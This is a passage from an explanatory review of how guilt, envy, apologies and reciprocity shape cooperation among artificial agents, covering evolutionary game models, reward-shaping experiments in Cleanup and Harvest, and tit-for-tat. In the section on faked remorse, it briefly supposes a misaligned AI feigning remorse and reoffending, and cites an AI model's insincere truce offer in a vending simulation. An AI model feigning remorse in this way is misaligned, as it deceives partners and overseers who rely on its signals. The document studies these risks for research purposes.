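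The next table gives total scores over ten rounds when γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1. Each row shows one strategy's scores against the others. The table omits the social unrepentant agent because it adds little here. The scores use the payoffs from the conference version, *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), because the table printed in 2025 deducts points from non-social repenters for watching their partners, which contradicts the paper's results.

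| | Cooperator | Defector | Non-social unrepentant | Non-social repenter | Social repenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 10 | −10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Defector** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| **Non-social unrepentant** | 5 | −15 | −15 | 3 | 3 |
| **Non-social repenter** | 9.5 | −10.5 | −10.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| **Social repenter** | 9.4 | −1 | −10.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Two social repenters both defect in the first round and earn nothing. Each then loses 1.6 points and cooperates for nine rounds, ending with 7.4. Together they earn 14.8 points, compared with 20 for two cooperators. Against a defector, a social repenter sees no guilt and keeps defecting, so it loses only 0.1 points per round for watching its opponent. A non-social repenter starts cooperating anyway and ends with −10.5 points, while the defector gets 18.

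### How strategies spread

An agent compares its score with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other agent's lead. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the other agent is 1 point ahead and 27% when it is 1 point behind. Among AI agents, the equivalent might be owners who switch to whichever agent seems to earn more.

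Occasionally, an agent also switches to a random strategy. If these switches are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one appears. The population then moves between states in which everyone plays the same strategy, and Cimpeanu and colleagues calculate the fraction of time it spends in each.

They compare strategies in pairs by risk dominance. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if A earns more on average in a population split evenly between the two. In symbols, this means that

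π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B),

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. In a large population, a single A is then more likely to take over a population of Bs than a single B is to take over a population of As. But both may be very unlikely.

A social repenter earns 9 − γ − γs with its own kind and −10γs against a defector, whereas a defector earns 0 against either. Social repenters therefore risk-dominate defectors if

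γ + 11γs < 9.

In the table, the left-hand side is 2.6, so the condition holds easily. Guilt can't be too cheap, though. Social repenters risk-dominate non-social unrepentant agents only if

γ > 1 + γs/9.

Below that level, the guilt penalty is too small to deter an agent from defecting, taking the penalty and defecting again, while its partner sees the penalty as a sign of remorse and cooperates. Social unrepentant agents are a weaker threat because they also lose γs. Social repenters risk-dominate them if γ + γs is above 1.

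At γs = 0.1, γ must be between about 1.01 and 7.9 to meet both conditions. At γs = 0.5, the range narrows to between about 1.06 and 3.5, and above γs = 0.72 no value of γ meets both. In the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), the same calculation over ten rounds gives γ + 11γs < 18 and γ > 1.5 + γs/9.

Even within these limits, social repenters don't last forever. When everyone is a social repenter, every partner repents, so non-social repenters gain a slight advantage by saving the 0.1 points spent on watching a partner. Once they have taken over, defectors can exploit them for 18 points each and quickly replace them. Social repenters can then invade the defectors, and the cycle starts again. The cycle can also pass through cooperators. If γ + γs is above 1, cooperators risk-dominate social repenters because they lose no points to guilt. So a guilt cost high enough to keep out unrepentant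 agents also lets in cooperators, which defectors then exploit.

### When everyone can meet everyone

In a well-mixed population, any agent can meet and copy any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues' conference paper reports results for such a population of 100 agents, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and γ = 1.5.

| Cost of social guilt, γs | Time as social repenters | Time as defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 44% |
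| 0.1 | 24% | 73% |
| 0.5 | about 0% | about 100% |

When γ is only 0.1 and watching is free, social repenters dominate the population just 3% of the time, and defectors and unrepentant agents dominate the rest. Non-social repenters never dominate for more than about 1% of the time. The 2025 paper finds that cooperation peaks when γ is close to *c* and is higher when *b* is 4.

The last row of the table looks odd, since social repenters still risk-dominate defectors at γs = 0.5 (the sum is 7, below 9). But watching lowers the payoff of a lone social repenter among defectors and brings it nothing in return. It breaks even only when enough other agents are also social repenters. If watching didn't lower its payoff, it would do as well as the defectors. Social repenters have to make up about 12% of the population to earn more than defectors at γs = 0.1, and about 42% at γs = 0.5. In a population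 of 100, the second threshold means they would have to grow from one agent to more than 40 by chance alone. Risk dominance shows which of the two takeovers is more likely, but it is weak evidence that either will happen.

The model builds on an earlier one in which social guilt cost nothing extra. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the two kinds of guilt in separate populations. With non-social guilt, defectors took over whatever the value of γ. With social guilt, repenters risk-dominated both defectors and unrepentant agents for any γ between 1 and 9, again with ten rounds, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. But they were the most common strategy only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5, or between about 1 and 5 when *b* was raised to 4.

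Pereira and colleagues also tried higher thresholds for guilt. With a threshold of *G*, an agent defects for *G* + 1 rounds before it feels guilty and repents, so it has fewer rounds left to cooperate and make up for the payoff it loses to guilt. The upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 9 − *G*. At *G* = 5, an agent defects six times and cooperates four times, and guilt is an advantage only if γ is below 4. Repenters did well at a wide range of thresholds, but a population cooperates most at the lowest threshold that still lets repenters spread.

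### Why neighbours help

Because AI agents may not meet at random, Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed their agents on networks, where each agent plays with its neighbours and copies only them. One network was a square lattice of 900 agents with four neighbours each. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. Each simulation began with all six strategies in roughly equal numbers and ran for a million steps.

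On the lattice with *b* = 2, social repenters dominated for γ between about 1 and 8, as long as γs was 0 or 0.1. In the well-mixed population, a γs of 0.1 was enough for defectors to dominate most of the time. Some non-social repenters also survived on the lattice at intermediate γ. The scale-free network gave similar results at *b* = 2. At *b* = 4, it produced more cooperation than the lattice, and non-social repenters became common across the whole range of costs.

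Agents that are so easy to exploit can survive when they cluster. Suppose *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and γ = 1. Over ten rounds, a non-social repenter earns 26 points with its own kind and −10 against a defector, and the defector earns 36 from it. In a well-mixed population split evenly between the two, repenters average 8 points per partner and defectors 18, so the defectors spread. Now suppose a block of repenters meets a block of defectors along a straight line on the lattice. A repenter at the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one defector, and earns 3 × 26 − 10 = 68. The defector opposite has only one repenter neighbour and earns 36. Defectors at the border will therefore tend to copy the repenters.

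At *b* = 2, the defectors score higher at the same border, by 18 points to 14. This fits the finding that non-social guilt did best when cooperation was worth more. Clusters can also contain more than one strategy. Cimpeanu and colleagues found repenters living among unconditional cooperators, which don't exploit them. On scale-free networks, such clusters can form around hubs.

Guilt doesn't account for all of this cooperation, because cooperators without guilt can survive on networks for the same reason. On the lattice at *b* = 4, they were the dominant strategy over a wide range of costs, and social repenters dominated only when γ was high. Some groups of AI agents also won't have stable neighbours. Agents that trade with strangers on an open market are closer to the well-mixed population, where guilt did much worse.

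### Apologies and faked remorse

In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, guilty agents defect first and repent afterwards, although nothing forces them to defect. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) studies a more natural role for guilt, repairing cooperation after a mistake. In each round of the game, an agent usually has a 1% chance of making the wrong move by accident. The payoffs are T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0. After each round there is usually a 95% chance of another, so an encounter lasts 20 rounds on average.

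Mistakes are a serious problem for a strategy called the grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. If two such agents play 20 rounds, the chance that at least one defects by accident and ends their cooperation is about 33%. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone agent also plays the grim trigger, but it apologises after defecting and forgives a partner that apologises. Apologising lowers the agent's payoff, but one apology can save many rounds of cooperation.

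Forgiveness gives defectors a reason to fake remorse. A faker defects in every round and apologises each time, and its apology works with probability *p*. If all its apologies worked, a faker would earn 3 points a round from a guilt-prone partner, minus the points it loses by apologising. Two guilt-prone agents earn about 2 points a round each, so an apology would have to lose the faker more than 1 point for faking to do worse. Even if every agent loses the same number of points per apology, the loss makes faking less profitable, because a faker apologises every round and a guilt-prone agent only about once in a hundred rounds.

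If fake apologies sometimes fail, apologisers don't need to give up as many points for guilt to survive, because a partner that sees through a fake stops cooperating for the rest of the encounter. Rosenstock and O'Connor tested this by starting 10,000 simulated populations with random mixes of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, and counting how many ended up guilt-prone. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt spread most often if apologisers gave up 0.4 points, of the amounts tested. When they worked 90% of the time, the best amount was 0.2. When faking was harder still, giving up any points made guilt less likely to spread, because sincere agents lost points for protection they no longer needed. Guilt also did better when encounters were longer, and when partners demanded more from an apologiser who seemed insincere.

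Fakers never persist in the long run. Once they have driven out the agents they were fooling, their apologies lower their payoffs and bring no reward, so plain defectors replace them. This helps a designer little, because the population still ends in defection. Defection is always stable in this model, even when guilt is also stable.

The unrepentant agents in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model also fake guilt, in a sense. In the running example, a non-social unrepentant agent earns 46 − 10γ points over ten rounds against a social repenter, while two social repenters earn 28 − γ − γs each. Established social repenters can therefore keep non-social unrepentant agents out only if agents lose slightly more than 2 points each time they feel guilt. An agent that could display guilt without losing points would earn 46 and leave its partner with less than 1. Social guilt protects an agent against defectors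 that show no guilt, but an agent that fakes guilt convincingly can exploit a social repenter almost as badly as it could exploit an unconditional cooperator.

This may be the biggest obstacle for AI agents. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock says of a current chatbot that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry", and that it is unclear what an AI could verifiably give up, other than actual money. A misaligned system might feign remorse and then offend again if others can't inspect how it works. Opus's insincere offer of a truce in the vending simulation would have fooled a guilt-prone agent that relied on messages to judge remorse. A payment to the injured partner would be better evidence if it exceeded what the next defection would earn.

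### What the models leave out

The agents in all three models follow a few simple rules. They don't predict what their partners will do, and they can't invent new ways to cheat. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave out agents that always cooperate to avoid guilt, because if no one makes mistakes, these agents behave exactly like unconditional cooperators. This omission makes the results hard to apply to the guilt terms economists have proposed, which work mainly by making an agent anticipate guilt and so avoid defecting.

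The six strategies also don't include an agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. With its own kind, such an agent would earn 10 points over ten rounds, compared with 7.4 for a social repenter at the costs in the table. Against a defector, it would earn −1, the same as a social repenter. The model therefore shows that guilt-prone agents can survive among agents without guilt, but not that guilt is better than simple reciprocity. Guilt might have an advantage when agents make mistakes, but neither Cimpeanu and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues include mistakes. Rosenstock and O'Connor do, but they point out that reciprocators can also recover from mistakes without apologies, for example by retaliating only after two defections.

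Another assumption is that agents can see one another's guilt. Pereira and colleagues treat an apology as an honest signal. In the later model, an agent that gives up γs of its payoff always learns correctly whether its partner would feel guilty. If agents sometimes got this wrong, a social repenter might keep defecting on a partner that had sincerely repented, or cooperate with one that hadn't.

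None of the models explains how guilt first arises. Cimpeanu and colleagues put guilty agents into the population from the start or let agents switch to guilt at random. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone strategy succeeds only when an agent both apologises and forgives those who apologise, and they acknowledge that they don't explain how the two behaviours became linked. This gap matters less for AI than for biology, because a designer can build both behaviours into the same agent. But in a well-mixed population where watching partners lowers an agent's payoff, the first few such agents would lose to the defectors around them, so a designer would have to introduce many at once or let them deal mainly with one another.

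## What do learning agents do when guilt or envy is part of their reward?

The agents in these evolutionary models switch between a few ready-made strategies. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without any and isn't told which actions count as cooperating, so it has to learn by trial and error both how to cooperate and whether cooperating increases its reward.

Reward shaping means adding terms to a game's reward so that agents learn something they wouldn't learn from the game alone. A designer can add Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being ahead of others (guilt) or behind them (envy). The agents learn from the shaped reward, but researchers usually judge the outcome by material payoffs.

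### Two games about apples

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested guilt and envy in two video games for five agents. Each agent moves around a grid, sees only the area near it and learns independently of the others. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats.

- **Cleanup** is a public goods game. Waste builds up in a river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow in a field some distance away. The game starts with so much waste that no apples grow at all. An agent can clean the river, but it earns nothing for doing so and has to leave the field.
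- **Harvest** rewards restraint. Apples grow back only where others remain nearby. The chance per step is 5% with three or more apples close by, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Agents that strip a patch therefore destroy it for the rest of the game, which lasts 1,000 steps.

In both games, agents can fine one another with a beam. A hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that fires.

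Agents seldom eat at the same moment, so a step-by-step comparison would make whoever had just eaten look rich and everyone else look poor. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards count for less:

running total = γλ × previous running total + reward on this step,

where γλ is a number below 1. An agent's shaped reward on each step is then

own reward − α × (others' average lead over it) − β × (its average lead over the others).

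Both averages cover the other four agents, and negative leads count as zero. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05.

That guilt weight has a larger effect than its size suggests, because the same lead lowers the agent's reward on every step until the lead fades. If γλ is 0.95, one apple adds 1 to the agent's lead at first, 0.95 on the next step, 0.9025 on the one after, and 20 summed over all steps. If the agent is ahead of everyone throughout, it loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point of shaped reward, which cancels the value of the apple. The weight therefore isn't comparable with the 0.4 an agent needs in the running example, where guilt is subtracted only once.

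### Direct and indirect routes to cooperation

Guilt makes getting ahead less attractive to the agent itself. Envy works indirectly, by giving an agent a reason to fine those who get ahead, and the fines make defection less attractive to them. Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately and compared the results of each with those of selfish agents.

In Cleanup, when all five agents were prone to guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total payoff rose well above that of selfish agents. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for the others to eat. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

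In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents were prone to it. An agent's lead depends on where apples grow, so guilt doesn't reliably indicate overharvesting. But one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much. The formula makes fining worthwhile for the envious agent. At α = 5, if it is 10 points behind one other agent and ahead of the rest, it loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 points of shaped reward on every step. It loses only 1 point by firing the beam, which wipes out the other agent's lead.

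The envious agent gains from harming its target whether or not the target eats less afterwards, so its fines are closer to spite than to instrumental punishment. In a simpler game, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave the poorer one a button that removed the other's apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In Harvest, the apples lasted, but the group lost a large part of their value to fines from the beam.

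Guilt avoids that waste, but it works only if most of the group is prone to it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable", and their appendix includes a simple model of this. Suppose cooperating earns *c* in the short term and defecting earns a larger amount, *d*. If a share *x* of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of those agents by *d* − *c* and level with the rest. With a guilt weight of *k*, guilt reduces the defector's reward by *kx*(*d* − *c*), which is more than it gains by defecting only if *kx* is above 1. More than half the group must therefore already be cooperating if *k* is 2, and guilt is never enough if *k* is below 1. Here *k* covers all the guilt that a lead causes while it lasts, so it can be much larger than β. Selfish members keep *x* low, which weakens everyone else's reason to cooperate, as in the public goods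 game.

Both routes also depend on the penalties arriving quickly. A reinforcement learner has trouble connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later, such as apples that fail to grow back. Guilt and envy give it a signal almost immediately. To test whether this mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. The shaped reward therefore seems to work partly as an early warning. An agent that could foresee the long-term damage would need the warning less, but would still have a reason to let others do the cleaning.

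Hughes and colleagues present their returns as graphs, but Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give numbers for them in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They list a total payoff of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the agents with guilt and envy terms, compared with 89 and 485 for selfish agents that they trained themselves. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very well even though no agent has learned restraint, because the others have one fewer competitor.

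### Who does the work?

A group can earn a high total payoff while dividing work and rewards very unequally. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that valued the whole group's payoff. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with nothing.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from its target. An agent with a 45° target dislikes being ahead or behind, like one with both guilt and envy, while an agent with a 90° target is an extreme altruist.

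McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In some populations, all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total payoff and, in brackets, a measure of equality that runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

| Targets in the population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
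| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

In populations of pure altruists, every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agent had to eat them. A few did so, against their own preferences, and received most of the rewards.

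McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help. Mixed populations had a higher median payoff than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in the Harvest variant and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But the researchers trained no uniform population with a 75° target, so the best result in Cleanup may come from the target rather than the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference. They also set the preference strength to the level that worked best for pure altruists, which may have put the 45° agents at a disadvantage.

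In mixed populations, the preferences affected behaviour as expected. Agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and left to clean while apples were still in view. In the Harvest variant, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch.

### Guilt compared with altruism

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents like those of Hughes and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm and compared them with altruists, which gain reward when the others' average running total rises. They tuned each design on three training runs and tested it on eight new ones. The table below gives total payoffs in Cleanup, with the poorest agent's payoff in brackets.

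| Agents in the group | Selfish | Guilt and envy terms | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 (48) | 820 (216) | 1,010 (0) |
| 5 | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,530 (0) |
| 7 | 313 (5) | 345 (11) | 2,609 (0) |

Altruistic agents produced more than agents trained with guilt in every group, but at least one altruist earned nothing. In the group of five, the two poorest altruists did 96% of the cleaning. Agents trained with guilt produced less but shared it more evenly, though almost all of their advantage disappeared in the group of seven. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind. That can't explain the result with seven agents, because the envy weight, which penalizes falling behind, had been tuned to zero. The guilt weight of 0.03 may have been too small for a group of that size.

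With a strong guilt penalty, agents avoided getting ahead by not eating at all. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too. Mohamed and colleagues dealt with this by judging each agent partly on what it was likely to earn next. Their agents also estimated one another's rewards from what they saw instead of reading them directly. With both changes, a group of five earned 1,353 points, the poorest agent earned 252, and all five shared the cleaning about equally. But when agents saw only their surroundings instead of the whole map, they misjudged one another's prospects and earned nothing.

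Envy did much worse in this study than in the original. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, groups with guilt and envy terms averaged −1,935 points, compared with 211 for selfish agents, because members of the groups with those terms fired at one another. The 95% interval is plus or minus 4,576, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Hughes and colleagues had shown that one envious agent could police four others. If every agent is envious and the beam takes 50 points from its target, policing can turn into mutual retaliation.

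Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried combining altruism with a taste for equality. An agent's utility in their design is

(0.3 × own payoff^ρ + 0.7 × partner's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1, the formula is plain altruism, with more weight on the partner's payoff than on the agent's own. Lower values of ρ make unequal payoffs less attractive. The agents apply the formula to future payoffs, so they don't treat a partner that is about to benefit as badly off.

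In a two-player Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined preference, but in two of ten with guilt and envy terms. Total payoff per step was 0.31 with the combined preference, 0.14 with guilt and envy, and 0.12 for selfish agents. Wei and colleagues found that guilt and envy reduced inequality mainly by making the free rider leave some apples for its partner, not by increasing cleaning. When they varied the two parts of their own formula, agents with more altruism cleaned more, and agents with more concern for equality shared the cleaning more evenly. In Harvest, agents with guilt and envy terms earned 0.43 per step, less than the 0.49 of selfish agents, though that comparison used a single random seed.

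### Agents with different opportunities

Guilt and envy terms are based on the assumption that a gap in rewards means somebody has behaved badly. This works if all agents have the same opportunities, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how it goes wrong when they don't. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Because the cooperator is ahead, the guilt term applies to it, even though it was the one cheated, and the envy term applies to the defector.

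Learning agents made similar mistakes. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents on Harvest, with apples worth 0.5 points to half of them and 1.5 to the rest. When the reward included guilt and envy terms, the low earners stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. With McKee and colleagues' target angles, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, because temporarily removing those agents from the game narrowed the gap in earnings.

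Demir and colleagues address this by rescaling each agent's running total before comparing it with anyone else's, so that 0 is the lowest value the agent has reached so far and 1 is the highest. In the prisoners' case, the cheated cooperator then scores 0 and the defector scores 1, so the guilt falls on the defector. They also let a designer hold more powerful agents to a stricter standard, and had agents learn about distant agents from those nearby. With these changes, both halves of the group in Harvest cooperated and used the beam less.

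Rescaling involves a moral choice, however. An agent that has always earned little scores 1 when it matches its record, and so does a rich agent that matches a much higher one. The method corrects for differences that nobody is to blame for, but it also removes any reason for the richer agent to reduce them.

### A guilt weight taken from people

Guilt can also depend on what a partner expected, as in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns that idea into a shaped reward. The agent estimates how much its partner expected to earn, using its beliefs about what the partner will do and about what the partner thinks the agent will do. It doesn't need to know whether the partner is also prone to guilt.

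Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, use a similar penalty but try to measure its weight in people. In their data, 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery. Sometimes a participant chose for both players, and sometimes the partner did. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds. Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had, and they used this number as the guilt weight.

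Mehta and Shah then trained two agents to take turns choosing for both. If the choosing agent picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average, the choosing agent loses the shortfall multiplied by the weight. Mehta and Shah compared four weights.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Total payoff | Average guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.1 |
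| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 | 2.9 |

People made the safe choice 48.4% of the time when they chose for both players, so the agents with the measured weight came closest. But this is weak evidence that the measurement worked. The estimated weight has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16, including no guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents with only one random seed at each weight, and in another run the agents with a weight of 1 might have come closer to people's choices.

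Another problem is that 1.118 is a number of points on a happiness scale, but the agents use it to multiply lottery points. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, so the close match may be a coincidence. In the four runs, safe choices became more common as the weight rose, so a weight slightly above 1.118 would probably have matched people even better.

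Guilt in this task makes the agent reluctant to gamble on someone else's behalf. A typical lottery gives about 15 points more or less than its average, with equal probability. With a guilt weight of 1.118, guilt lowers the agent's expected reward from the lottery by 1.118 × 15/2 ≈ 8.4 points, so the agent gambles only if the lottery's average is at least 8.4 points higher than the safe option.

Total payoff was highest without guilt, at 22.7 compared with 18.4 for agents with the measured guilt weight. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that a designer who looked only at welfare would have chosen no guilt. Much of the gap seems to be the guilt penalty itself. Agents with a weight of 0.5 made only one more safe choice in 20 rounds than selfish agents did, yet their total was 2.3 lower, close to their average penalty of 2.1. Adding the penalty back raises the total for agents with the measured weight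 to about 21.3, so guilt probably reduced their material payoff by about 1.4.

Guilt had little chance of raising the total payoff because the task isn't a social dilemma. Both players face the same odds, so the choice that is best on average for the chooser is also best on average for the partner. Guilt can still make the partner's payoff safer and the two payoffs more equal.

Matching human behaviour and improving outcomes are therefore separate aims, and they can conflict in a real dilemma too. Many people defected in the prisoner's dilemmas that Hashidate cites, so an agent whose guilt weight reproduced their choices would often defect as well. Matching people makes sense if the agent's job is to predict or simulate them, but human behaviour is at best a starting point for getting agents to cooperate.

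### Choosing the size of the weight

In a simple game, a designer can calculate the weight from the payoffs, as with the threshold of 0.4 in the running example. In a game like Cleanup, nobody knows in advance what each course of action will earn, so researchers try several weights and keep the best.

The results don't transfer well from one game to another. For their agents with direct access to others' rewards, Mohamed and colleagues settled on a guilt weight of 0.03 in Cleanup with three or seven agents, but 1 in a game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each give up a point to pull a lever so that the others can leave and earn 10 points each. With a weight of 1, the group reached the highest possible total. One likely reason the weights differ is that Escape Room lasts at most five steps and Cleanup lasts 1,000, so an agent in Cleanup is penalized for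 the same lead many more times. A designer can allow for this by calculating the total guilt from one extra point, which is about β/(1 − γλ) in a long game if the agent stays ahead of everyone. Once that total exceeds 1, the guilt outweighs the point. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out weights above 1 for people for the same reason, and a designer who exceeds the limit by accident can end up with agents that refuse to eat.

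The best weight also depends on what the designer measures. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings once by total payoff and once by Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. In Cleanup with five agents, the design with the best total in tuning earned 1,405 points in the test runs, but its poorest agent got only 5. The design with the best Nash welfare earned 1,353, about 4% less, and its poorest agent got 252. But Nash welfare can also favour designs whose agents are equal because they all earn little, as happened with some designs in Harvest.

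The weights chosen by tuning also depend on the partners an agent meets during it. McKee and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights in groups whose members all had the same kind of preference, so the procedure never penalised a weight for making agents easy to exploit. In the running example, an agent without envy and with a guilt weight of 0.6 cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Raising the weight to 0.9 lowers this threshold to 29%. That makes cooperation easier to start among guilt-prone agents, but it also means that the agent can cooperate with a stranger it thinks will probably defect. A designer who expects selfish partners should therefore include them in tuning, and will probably end up with a smaller weight.

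## When does copying a partner's behaviour produce cooperation?

How much weight an agent should give to guilt or altruism depends on whom it will meet. An agent that copies its partner avoids this problem, because its cooperation rises and falls with the partner's. But "copying" can mean two things. An agent that reciprocates treats its partner as the partner treated it, while an agent that follows the rule economists call "imitate the best" does whatever the highest earner did. Reciprocity can make cooperation profitable even for a selfish partner, whereas copying the highest earner tends to spread defection.

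### Tit-for-tat

The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the four features that Axelrod thought explained its success: it is nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (a partner can easily understand it and adapt), provocable (it retaliates) and forgiving (it cooperates again as soon as its partner does).

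In the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A partner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, so it finishes with 14 and tit-for-tat with 9. Against the same partner, an agent that always cooperated would get 0 and the defector would get 50. Tit-for-tat can never finish more than 5 points behind its partner, however long they play, because the partner can't exploit it a second time without first cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which closes the 5-point gap.

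A selfish partner may do best by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. If it defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. Defecting once therefore has no net benefit on average if the chance of a next round is at least 2/3, meaning that encounters last three or more rounds on average. Defecting forever scores even lower at those odds. But if both players know which round is the last, a selfish partner will defect in it, because tit-for-tat has no chance to reply.

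### What one mistake does

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B's move** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **A's points** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **B's points** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

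B retaliates in round 4 for the accident, A retaliates in round 5 for the retaliation, and so on. After eight rounds each has 21 points instead of 24. Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the agent due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the agent due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake.

If mistakes are equally likely for either move, in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation. Each agent averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. Making mistakes rarer delays the first retaliation but doesn't raise the long-run average.

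A generous version of tit-for-tat forgives some defections. Suppose each agent forgives a defection 25% of the time. B then has a 25% chance of cooperating in round 4, which would prevent the feud. On average, the agents retaliate three times before one of them forgives. The drawback is that a partner that always defects now gets 2 points a round instead of 1. If the agent forgives more than a third of the time, a partner also benefits from occasional cheating, however long the encounter lasts, because it gains 2 points from each defection and loses 3 only if the agent retaliates.

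Another remedy is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. That would have prevented the feud in the table. But a partner that works out the rule can defect every other round, averaging 4 points a round while the agent averages 1.5.

Mistakes can spread further when agents cooperate with anyone who has a reputation for treating others well. Suppose Ann wrongly remembers Carl as a defector and refuses to help him. Bob, who thinks well of Carl, now thinks badly of Ann and refuses to help her, and anyone who still thinks well of Ann will think badly of Bob. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) modelled a population with private opinions like these and added an artificial agent with a fixed strategy and a single, consistent record of everyone's reputation. A small share of interactions with this agent was enough to promote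 cooperation under most of the reputation rules they tried. The artificial agent made justified refusals easier to recognise, so fewer of them damaged the refuser's reputation. The rest of the population was simulated too, and giving the artificial agent a single record assumes away the disagreements that several independent agents would have.

### Agents that mimic a player

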